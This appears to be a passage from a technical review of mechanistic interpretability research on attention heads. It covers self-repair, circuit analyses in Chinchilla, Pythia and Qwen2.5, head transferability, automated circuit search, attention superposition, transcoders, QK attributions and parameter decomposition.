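When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They called the eight heads with the largest effects backup name movers.

This is an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for a missing one. Copy suppression is one cause. When no head strongly predicts the name, heads 10.7 and 11.10 have nothing to suppress, so they stop lowering its logit. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in this task to these two heads.

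Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect on ordinary text in several model families. They start from a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the correct next token without passing through any other component. Self-repair is then

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

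Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied enormously between tokens. On some tokens the compensation was larger than the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of the cause is the final normalisation, whose divisor S grows with the length of the residual vector. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and all the other contributions grow. For a head with no attention or MLP layers after it,

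change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, a head contributes 0.3 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term, from rescaling the whole logit, is +0.3, and the second, from losing the head's contribution, is −0.306. Removing the head therefore changes the logit by only −0.006, so the head appears to contribute almost nothing, even though no other component has responded to its removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. They trace another part to small sets of MLP neurons that normally erase some of a head's output and erase less when the head is removed.

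Self-repair distorts any ranking of heads by the damage their removal causes. If two heads can each supply the answer alone, removing either one does little damage, so both rank below a head that makes a small contribution with no backup. Counting how many heads must be removed before the model fails a task can overstate how many it uses, because the count includes backups that the intact model may not use.

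### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested these methods on a large model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads in all. The task was to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter from A to D. The full model scored 68%, while a 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the level of guessing. Because the smaller version lacked the ability, it could not be used to study the circuit.

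Direct effects take little compute to measure even at this size, because one run gives them for every component. Lieberum and colleagues found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) produced 80% of the total positive direct effect. When they patched in all 45 from a prompt with a different correct letter, the model mostly switched to that letter.

The most interesting group, the correct-letter heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the logits. Their queries depend on earlier heads that move information from the right answer's text to the end of the prompt. Their value circuits read what many MLPs have written at the letter positions.

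Lieberum and colleagues studied what the queries and keys represent. After subtracting averages, they could compress both to three dimensions without loss, and the keys for the four letters formed the corners of a tetrahedron. The number three probably reflects the four answer options, because four points measured from their average always fit in three dimensions. The compression does show that most other variation in the keys and queries doesn't affect the heads on this task.

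They guessed that the three dimensions encode an item's place in a list. If so, the compressed heads should also work when the options have other labels. The compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss with random capital letters, and the heads barely contributed with the numbers 1 to 4. The heads' queries and keys seem to combine general information about list order with information specific to the letters A to D. The compressed values also failed to work with new labels, as expected if the heads copy the letter itself.

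The methods located the last steps of the circuit in a model with 36 times as many heads as GPT-2 small, but did not fully explain what the heads in those steps compute. Lieberum and colleagues left out how the model determines the answer, and they treated each MLP as a single unit. They also could not explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Self-repair is one possible explanation.

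### Whether circuits persist as models grow

If large models used the same circuits as small ones, researchers could study a small model first and check the result in a large one. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looked for circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It found the same kinds of heads at different sizes, including induction heads, successor heads, name movers and copy-suppression heads. These heads also appeared after similar amounts of training, about 2 to 8 billion tokens for name movers.

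The individual heads were less stable. During training, one head could lose a role and another take it on, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models also needed more components for the same task. A researcher could therefore carry over a list of roles from a small model, but would have to find the heads that fill them again in the larger one.

The details of a head's role can also differ between models. Copy-suppression heads work against the correct name in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they help by suppressing the wrong one. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can learn, which rules out Chinchilla's letter-matching and makes agreement across sizes more likely.

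### Comparing Pythia with Qwen2.5

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that the design of the attention layers matters more than size. He compared Pythia, in which every head has its own value matrix, with Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention. For each task, he removed heads one at a time until performance fell by 80%, and the table shows how many he removed. The last two columns cover facts that the particular model gets right and facts that every model in its family gets right.

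| Model | Query heads per value head | Indirect object | Induction | Facts, own set | Facts, shared set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-160M could not do the induction task to begin with, so its entry for that task means little. The comparison also has several problems, although the other rows appear to support the claim strongly.

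The two families differ in training data, tokeniser and training method as well as attention design. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says that a proper test would require training matched models with and without grouped-query attention.

The counts also use different units. Removing a shared value head in Qwen2.5 disables all six or seven query heads that depend on it. If each removal in the induction test took out a separate value head, the numbers become:

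| Model | Removals | Query heads disabled | Share of the model's query heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 22 | 22 | 5.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28 | 28 | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 14 | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 36 | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 42 | 5.4% |

Counted by query heads, Qwen2.5's induction circuits are no more concentrated than Pythia's. The indirect-object result reverses, with six or seven query heads in Qwen2.5 and two to five in Pythia. The Qwen2.5 counts are upper limits, since perhaps only one query head in each group matters. Removing the query heads separately would test this.

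Another concern is that the top head for both indirect objects and factual recall is in layer 0 in the two larger Qwen2.5 models. Every later layer builds on that layer's output. Qwen2.5-1.5B has only two value heads per layer, so removing one halves what layer 0 can move between tokens. The model might then fail at almost anything. As a control for the indirect-object task, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no damage. Removing heads at other layers did no damage in the factual-recall test either. These results show that removing just any head doesn't break the task, but they don't show that the layer-0 head is specific to it. Measuring the loss on ordinary text after removing the layer-0 head would be a better control.

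The results for the smallest Qwen2.5 model also conflict. Venkatesh writes that Qwen2.5-0.5B needs eight removals to break factual recall, but his table gives one. He describes the circuit as suddenly collapsing to a single bottleneck between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but if the table is right, the number of removals is the same at both sizes.

Results for Pythia also depend on the test. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) identified small induction circuits of three to six heads in models from 51 million to 7 billion parameters, including Pythia 1B. Removing them did far more damage than removing random heads from the same layers. In Pythia 1B, three heads accounted for 94% of the possible effect. But Xu measured how often the model's top prediction was right, and the intact Pythia 1B was right on only about 4% of the test sequences. Such a weak ability is easier to destroy than it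 is to raise the prediction error as far as Venkatesh required. A figure such as "22 heads" therefore depends on the measure and the threshold as well as the model.

### Heads that matter but don't transfer

Even when a head clearly matters, it is easy to overstate what it does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four claims about a head:

- **Necessary:** removing the head damages one task more than others.
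- **Decodable:** a simple classifier can tell from the head's activation what the prompt asks for.
- **Reversible:** after removing the head, putting back its original output on the same prompt repairs the damage.
- **Transferable:** moving its activation into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model perform the first operation.

Only the last claim shows that the head carries an instruction such as "add" in a form the model can reuse. Quirke tested heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates and clock times.

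In Qwen2.5, removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer on a clock-time task by 1.875, which cuts its probability to about 15% of what it was. The largest effect on any other kind of prompt was 0.486. Restoring the output of the leading head, head 0 of layer 0, over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then moved this head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so the activation was carrying general information about the source prompt rather than addition specifically.

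The table shows some of the other heads. The last column gives the change in the log-probability of the source prompt's answer.

| Model and task | Head (layer.head) | Damage repaired on the same prompt | Effect in a different prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, digits | 0.5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama 3, comparison | 8.11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama 3, comparison | 6.4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 102% | +0.001 |

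In all eight cases where restoring a head or set of heads over the prompt repaired the damage, the transfer failed or did no better than the controls.

Quirke interprets the failed transfers cautiously. The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with only 25 items per task. The method did find transferable states elsewhere. A known task vector raised the success rate in Qwen2.5 from 27% to 80% when the prompt didn't already specify the task, but it could not override an explicit instruction. The failures might therefore mean that these heads hold no reusable instruction, or that this kind of patch can't override a conflicting prompt.

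Venkatesh also lists head 0 of layer 0 as the top head for factual recall in Qwen2.5-7B. Quirke found that this head carries broad prompt information, which fits the suspicion that removing it causes general damage. But Quirke's removals were fairly selective, and the other prompts in the screen included factual questions. The results may differ because Quirke removed individual query heads, while Venkatesh's removals disabled a whole group.

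### Splitting a change into values and attention

When a head's output differs between two runs, either the values have changed or the attention weights have, or both. Write a_j and x_j for the weight and the input at position j in the first run, and a_j′ and x_j′ in the second. Then

change in output = Σ_j a_j′ W_OV (x_j′ − x_j) + Σ_j (a_j′ − a_j) W_OV x_j

The first sum is the changed-value part and the second is the changed-attention part. The identity is exact because the terms a_j′ W_OV x_j cancel.

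Other exact splits are possible, however. Suppose a head has one relevant source position, where the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value from 1 to 3. The output rises from 0.2 to 2.4, a change of 2.2. By the formula above, values account for 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and attention for 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. If we instead use the old weight for the first part and the new value for the second, values account for 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and attention for 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The first split counts the joint effect of both changes, 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, under values, and the second counts it under attention, which is enough here to change which part looks more important.

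In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the first version to study how models report changes to their own activations. They added a concept vector to the residual stream at one of ten labelled tokens, without changing the text. The model had to name the affected token or answer "none". Three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters named the right token in 44% to 66% of trials on average, against 10% for guessing. The conditions were favourable because the team kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in an earlier round.

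Patching revealed two groups of heads. A set of 32 gate heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports any change, and one or two router heads in a later layer affect which token it names. When Zou and colleagues combined gate outputs from a change at one token with router outputs from a change at another, the models named the router heads' token in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' token in 3% to 5%.

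In all three models, removing the changed-value part in the gate heads hurt accuracy more than removing the changed-attention part. Some of this difference could arise because the changed-value part is defined to include the joint effect.

Zou and colleagues then used singular values to divide the changed-value part into components. For each component, they measured the size of the value change separately from how well the attention weights matched the positions where it occurred. Value changes for concepts that the models located well were only 1.04 to 1.22 times as large as those for concepts they located badly, but the attention weights matched their positions 1.13 to 3.85 times as well. A large value change has little effect if the head isn't attending to the position where it occurs. Removing the five largest components in each gate head did nearly as much damage as removing the whole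 changed-value part.

### Automated search and pattern mining

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, one step at a time. An exhaustive search would test every edge, or connection from one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if we count each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Llama 3 405B has about 147 million, even though its heads share keys and values. Testing each edge in a separate run would be far too slow.

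Tigges and colleagues used a shortcut called edge attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from gradients. For an edge from component u to component v,

estimated effect = (altered output of u − normal output of u) · (gradient of the score with respect to v's input)

Their version averages the gradient over several points between the normal and altered inputs. The number of runs no longer depends on the size of the model, although each run still takes more compute in a larger one. At every saved stage of training, they looked for the smallest set of edges that kept 80% of the model's performance. They left out the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models because of the compute required. They note that researchers seldom use Wang and colleagues' harder test for missing components because it is complex and takes a lot of compute.

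Searches that use little compute can give unstable answers. Quirke cites a 2025 analysis by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, who found that slight changes to the inputs or settings alter the circuits that common search methods find. Quirke also removed 256 random groups of 32 heads and inferred from the results which heads mattered. This method found the most important arithmetic head in Qwen2.5 but missed some of the five-head sets that direct removal had identified.

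Throughout training, Xu's method measures how much each head's outputs vary across many inputs. It then checks whether the head attends to the positions the task requires. Finally, it removes the candidate heads and compares the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers. The variation measure needs no labels, and it picked out the relevant heads in six copies of a 51-million-parameter model, each of which had learned the same task with different heads. In models of around a billion parameters, though, it mostly selected general-purpose heads in the first two layers, so finding the relevant heads depended on the attention check. That check only works if the researcher knows in advance which attention pattern to look for.

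In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) treated attention patterns as pictures and did not choose patterns in advance. Their data came from StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, the largest of which produces 1,920 patterns per input. They hid half of each picture and trained an image model to fill it in, using 72 million patterns and less than 100 GPU hours. The image model's errors were only slightly larger on StarCoder2 models left out of its training data.

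Katzy and colleagues could predict from attention patterns alone whether the code model's next output would be correct, with 55% to 70% accuracy depending on the task. Switching off heads that the predictor associated with errors raised the model's accuracy by up to 13.6%, but switching off too many made performance collapse. They suggest using the method to choose heads for closer study. The study covers only short, 256-token stretches of Java code, and the method ignores the value path, so it can't distinguish two heads with identical attention patterns even if one copies tokens and the other suppresses them.

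Some researchers now give the whole job to language-model agents. These agents are usually tested on published circuits, which a model may remember. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit and lists the head numbers, which it says were reported in earlier publications and tutorials. GPT-5 credits the original work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues worked at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. A fair test of such an agent would need a circuit that nobody has written about.

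## Learned decompositions of attention on ordinary text

Ablation and patching usually treat a head as one unit, which may be a mistake. The strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B also completes acronyms, and the three heads of the five-token memorisation model did not each handle a separate share of the pairs. Several groups have therefore trained new sets of components to stand in for heads, much as the features of a sparse autoencoder stand in for neurons.

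### When a head is the wrong unit

A head is polysemantic if it performs several unrelated behaviours. Some behaviours are also spread over several heads. Attention superposition, in the strict sense, is the further claim that a layer performs more behaviours than it has heads, so the behaviours share heads and interfere with each other.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, point out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. A neuron writes along a single direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A head can write along 64 or 128 directions, so it can put two behaviours in different directions, and later layers can distinguish them from that head's output alone.

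Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model of attention superposition. Anthropic generated five "true" attention features, each with its own attention pattern and OV circuit. A small model with only two heads then had to reproduce the features' combined output after a ReLU. It learned a single 2 × 5 matrix M, which mixes the five patterns into two and the five OV circuits into two.

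Let A_i be the pattern and W_i the OV circuit of feature i. Head k then has the pattern Σ_i M_ki A_i and the OV circuit Σ_j M_kj W_j. Adding up the two heads, the layer applies

Σ_i Σ_j (MᵀM)_ij A_i W_j

The result would be exact if MᵀM were the identity matrix, but with two heads its rank is at most 2, and the 5 × 5 identity has rank 5. The model could reproduce two features perfectly and drop the other three. If it keeps all five, some entries with i ≠ j must be nonzero, so the content of one feature moves along the pattern of another. If the columns of M were five unit vectors evenly spaced around a circle, each feature would interfere with its two neighbours at a strength of 0.31 and with the other two at −0.81. This interference does little damage if the patterns and OV circuits are mostly zeros, because the product of one feature's pattern and another's OV circuit is then mostly zero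 too. Consistent with this, Anthropic found that the five features formed a geometry like that of ordinary features in superposition when the OV circuits were sparse, and usually found no signs of superposition when they were dense.

The toy model shows that this kind of storage can work, but not that language models use it, because the experimenters chose the five features and gave the model their attention patterns. *Gated Attention Blocks*, a 2023 project, proposed a modified architecture that removes one kind of interference between heads, but again only in toy models.

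### Multi-token transcoders

In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for attention superposition in real language models. They call the results in *Progress on Attention* preliminary and ask readers to treat them like something a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

Their first attempt was an attention replacement layer, which has many more heads than the original layer and learns to give the same output from the same input. To keep the new heads simple, they penalised each one by

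(‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between 1/2 and 1

where ‖·‖ here is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The limits on β have a reason. Suppose all the singular values are 1. One head that holds n separate skip-trigrams costs (n × n)^β = n^(2β), while n simple heads cost n in total, which is less when β is above 1/2. An induction head that matches tokens along N directions and copies along M directions costs (NM)^β. Splitting it would take a simple head for every pairing of a matching direction with a copying direction, at a cost of NM, which is more when β is below 1. The penalty thus separates skip-trigrams but keeps an induction head whole.

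Some heads in the replacement layer implemented skip-trigrams or induction, but the results were messy. The team could not get the layer to train well and had no clear metric for comparing versions. They still think the approach could work, though not easily.

They then turned to multi-token transcoders. An ordinary transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a block's output from its input, one position at a time. The multi-token version adds movement between positions:

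1. An encoder reads the residual vector at each source position j and gives each feature f an activation z_f(x_j).
2. Each feature has a list of learned numbers c_fh, one per head, called its head loadings. They mix the original model's attention patterns into one pattern for that feature.
3. The feature's activations move along that pattern, and a decoder writes them at the destination i along a fixed direction d_f.

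In a formula,

output at i = Σ_f d_f Σ_j (Σ_h c_fh a^h_ij) z_f(x_j)

Each feature is a value circuit with one reading direction and one writing direction, and any number of heads can carry it. The attention weights a^h_ij come from the original model, so the method can't explain why the model attended where it did.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising inputs, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. The features that performed induction relied mostly on known induction heads, and several of these features often had nearly identical head loadings.

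To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version that confined each feature to a single head. It usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features to reach the same error. Its features also looked worse, and more often attended between tokens with no apparent relation. They took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. The result is good evidence that behaviours extend over several heads, but weaker evidence for superposition in the strict sense. If two heads with slightly different patterns move the same content, the restricted version needs two features where the unrestricted version needs one, even if the layer has enough heads for all its behaviours.

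They also asked whether a model computes what to move separately from where to move it. If so, features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder should do about as well when attention heads move them. In the closest comparison, where both versions had one head per feature, the autoencoder's features were much harder to interpret and, except when very few were active, gave similar or larger errors. This suggests that reading a value circuit without its attention pattern loses information, as it did for individual heads in the previous sections.

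### Value autoencoders and the size of a behaviour

Behaviours could also span several layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads. They trained one autoencoder on each layer and a third on both. At equal error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the other two combined.

The team saw this as significant evidence that attention representations cross layers, but a simpler explanation is possible. The residual stream carries much of its content unchanged from layer 4 to layer 10, so heads in both layers may read the same features of the same token for unrelated purposes. A joint autoencoder would save up to half its active features in that case too. The error is also measured on value vectors, whose basis is arbitrary, so an equivalent model could weight the errors differently.

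The team also asked how many dimensions a single attention behaviour moves. A skip-trigram needs one, while copying needs many. Features that belong to one larger behaviour should have similar head loadings, since they travel along the same attention pattern, so the team grouped the features by their loadings and counted the members of each group. The group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no separate populations and no preferred OV dimension. The two-layer value autoencoder gave much the same result. An analyst therefore can't assume that every behaviour is either a single direction or a wholesale copy.

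The attention score remained a problem. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reconstruct each head's pattern from pairs of query and key features, with each query feature interacting only with its matching key feature. They could not reach a reasonable error with few active features. In nearly every variation, about a thousand induction features accounted for almost all of the reconstruction, and adding more features did not help. They suspected that pairs of single directions are not enough to describe how attention patterns form.

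### Writing a score as a sum over features

An attribution graph maps how a model reached one output. Its nodes are the features active on the prompt, and its edges estimate how much each feature contributed to later ones. Anthropic's first graphs held the attention patterns fixed to make these contributions linear, as in the path expansion for attention-only models. They also summed the contributions of all heads along each edge. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that this leaves out which heads carried the information and why those heads attended where they did.

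For instance, Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The first kind of graph correctly shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't explain why the model picked that word over any other.

QK attributions fill this gap by extending the eight-term score of the two-token model. There, each input was a token vector plus a position vector. Here, a sparse autoencoder writes the residual vector at each position as a sum of features, a constant and an error:

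x_i = Σ_f u_f f + b + r_i

Substituting this for both the query and the key position gives

score = Σ_f Σ_g u_f v_g (fᵀ W_QK g) + terms with a constant or an error

where u_f and v_g are the strengths of feature f at the query and feature g at the key. The sum is exact because it includes the errors. If 100 features were active at each position, it would have 10,000 feature pairs, so a researcher sorts them and reads the largest.

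On the value side, the share of an edge that head h carries, its head loading, is

(strength of s) × (strength of t) × (tᵀ W_OV^h s) × (attention from t's position to s's position)

for a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer. Chains of heads would make this unmanageable, because their number grows exponentially with the layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid them by using features from every layer, so that each edge crosses only one. The cost is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt at hand.

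For "Aunt Sally", the heads that carried "Sally" forward attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team weakened the aunt-and-uncle features in the keys at "Sally", in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. With the attention patterns of all other heads frozen, weakening these features in fewer than half as many heads had the same effect, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

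The method also helps explain why Chinchilla's correct-letter heads attend to the letter of the right answer, which Lieberum and colleagues could only partly describe. In Haiku, similar heads have a "correct answer" feature on the key side. This feature interacts with a constant term in the query, so the heads always favour correct answers, and it interacts more strongly when the query carries a feature for answering a multiple-choice question. Finding where the "correct answer" feature comes from requires analysing earlier layers.

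QK attributions explain individual attention scores, but not how those scores compete in the softmax. An important low score at another position appears in the attributions, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find it.

### Four heads of Claude Haiku 3.5

Attributions explain one prompt at a time. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool that combines attributions with a head's attention patterns over a large body of ordinary text. Their four case studies use a dictionary of 10 million features and range from a head they could follow throughout to one they only partly understand.

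One head performed fuzzy induction by matching rhymes. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The query carried a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key carried one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The value circuit simply copied, mapping a feature for "this token is a line break" to one for "say a line break". Only the QK matching was fuzzy, so a token table for this head would look like that of an ordinary induction head.

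Earlier work had found that an early-layer head helps the model work out the width of a line of text, using character counts from the previous layer. Luger and colleagues found that the same head also attends from the second part of a split word to the first, as from "ability" to "interpret", and from the last three digits of a year to the leading 1, though neither behaviour is related to line width. The head's queries, keys and outputs fell into separate clusters for the three behaviours.

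Even so, they could not fully describe the simplest one. The tokeniser splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way, and the attributions for single examples suggested a rule that covers them all. But when the team tested each year, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986. The cut-off was not apparent from the attention patterns or the attributions, and it remains unexplained.

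**Answer selection.** The head that picks out the right option in multiple-choice questions had no such questions among its strongest examples on ordinary text. Its activations formed a single cloud without clusters. Its value circuit always copied what was stored at the attended token, and its QK circuit seemed to match a query for relevant content with content that the model had marked as relevant. Different examples used entirely different features, such as sentiment labels or speakers in a dialogue. Many of these features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them to similar keys.

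Luger and colleagues guess that this is one general behaviour, but are not fully convinced. They have checked only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

**Same-set suppression.** A head in the middle layers attends between names of places and people, in pairs that at first made little sense. For example, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did. The head was then tested on 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to a country, though one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, it attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with 20% expected by chance.

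After subtracting averages, a country's query has a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about 0.01 with those of foreign cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have a similarity of 0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the sign. The head gives low scores to the country's own cities, and the softmax shifts attention from them to the foreign city, so the head doesn't need to recognise the foreign city.

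On ordinary text the match was incomplete. Some of the head's strong examples had nothing to do with places, and others had places from only one region. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at "a", which this head's keys then read. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they used 51 other African countries instead, the median was 0.27. The suppression rule therefore held in this example, but it was not visible from the tokens alone. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated part of what the head does with places.

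### Splitting the weights themselves

The methods so far describe activations, whereas adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) divides the weight matrices into parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues developed it at the interpretability company Goodfire and described it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). VPD works on a model that is already trained, unlike weight-sparse training, which changes how the model learns.

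1. **Write each matrix as a sum of simple pieces.** Each piece U_c V_cᵀ has rank one, so it reads one direction and writes another:

   W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. Singular vectors also split a matrix into rank-one pieces, but they must be at right angles to each other. A learned decomposition can have more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the pieces can represent features in superposition.

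2. **Learn which pieces matter for each token.** A second network looks at the model's activations and gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each position. Training pushes these values down, so that as few pieces as possible count as necessary.

3. **Remove the rest in many combinations.** Each piece is multiplied by a number between g and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 may be on, off or in between. The model's final predictions should barely change, whatever the combination.

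4. **Search for the worst combination.** There are too many combinations to try, so training uses random ones and also adversarial ones, which an optimiser picks to do as much damage as possible.

The third step is stricter than switching off all the unimportant pieces at once. If two pieces write equal and opposite vectors, removing both changes nothing, so they would look unimportant in a simple ablation, but removing only one changes the output. The stricter test also rules out a trivial decomposition with a separate piece for every text, because those pieces spoil the output when they are partly switched on for other texts.

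Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters that they had trained on ordinary text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 stayed in use. An average position needs 205 of these, or 2.1%. The method reduces only the number of pieces needed per token, not the total size. Each piece has 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so the 10,000 together hold between 15 and 38 million, about as many as the 28 million weights in the original matrices.

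The table shows how well the pieces, without the remainder Δ, reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces used | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others partly on at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
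| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A loss of 2.94 means the typical probability of the correct token is about 20% lower than in the original model. The third row is better than the fourth, so the pieces counted as unimportant still contain something useful.

The adversarial results are much weaker. KL divergence, which measures how far two sets of predictions differ and is 0 when they agree, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160. Removing only "unimportant" pieces can therefore wreck the model. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is too much to expect, since an adversary can add up harmless noise from thousands of unused pieces, but they think much more robustness than this is possible.

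One result does favour VPD over transcoders. When the researchers gave VPD up to eight times as many pieces, it still used between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. Transcoders given larger dictionaries kept splitting their features into narrower ones. This at least suggests that the number of pieces is a property of the model and not simply the researchers' choice.

### Previous-token attention across heads

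VPD treats the query matrices of all six heads in a layer as one large matrix and splits it into pieces. Each query piece reads one direction of the residual stream and can write to the queries of every head. In the second attention layer, which Bushnaq and colleagues call layer 1, the query and key matrices have 15 and 48 pieces in use, while the value and output matrices have 226 and 97. The layer appears to move many kinds of information using attention patterns that depend on few features.

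For a query piece q and a key piece k, the contribution to one head's score is

(x_i · V_q) (U_qᵀ R U_k) (V_k · x_j)

where R is the rotation that rotary encoding applies for the distance between the two positions. This is again a sum over pairs, like QK attributions, except that the pairs come from the weights and are the same for every text.

Head 1 in this layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Most of this attention comes from a single pair of pieces, which are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens and interact most strongly at short distances. Both also have large weights in other heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the pair's query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them. Removing any other query piece made no visible difference.

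The team tested whether heads that attend to the same place also move the same content. They compared the directions that the heads' OV circuits read and write, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary. The reading directions overlapped about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less, and the writing directions about as much or slightly more. These effects are weak, as the team says, but they would make sense if the layer needs more directions from the previous token than the 128 that one OV circuit can pass on.

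Another query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually important only after "it", "there" or "here". This is because it matches two key pieces, one for "it" and one mainly for "there", and has nothing to match if neither appears earlier in the text. But the match is often too broad, and a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

Bushnaq and colleagues name several other limits. Their graphs show how strongly one piece influenced another on a given text, but can't compute the model's output by themselves. The method for building larger mechanisms groups only pieces that are important at the same position, so it would miss the connection between the query and key of an induction head. The model is also small, at 67 million parameters, and scaling further will need better use of compute. They suggest decomposing a model for one kind of text at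 a time to reduce the compute needed.

### Low-rank sparse attention and other methods

The replacement layer that Jermyn and colleagues could not train well has a more successful relative. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced each attention layer with thousands of small heads, whose OV circuits have rank one. A small head's output at position i is a single number times a fixed direction:

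z_i = Σ_j a_ij (w_v · x_j)

In a "Lorsa" layer, only the heads with the largest z are active at each position. The layer learns its own attention patterns, so it could in principle explain which positions the model attends to. But performance dropped when He and colleagues made the QK circuits smaller, so they kept them at full size and had groups of 64 or 128 small heads share each circuit.

Lorsa was trained on every layer of Pythia-160M and Llama 3.1 8B. In each Llama layer, it replaces the original 32 heads with about 32,000 small ones, of which 128 are active per token. The replacement has 256 separate attention patterns and eight times as many parameters as the original. Some of the small heads are narrow versions of known ones. For example, one performs induction only for the word "you", a function that two of Pythia's original heads share about equally. In Llama, six small heads fetch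 the numbers in "36+62=". Three of them respond to 36, one because it lies between 27 and 43 and the other two because of its last digit, and only 36 meets all three conditions.

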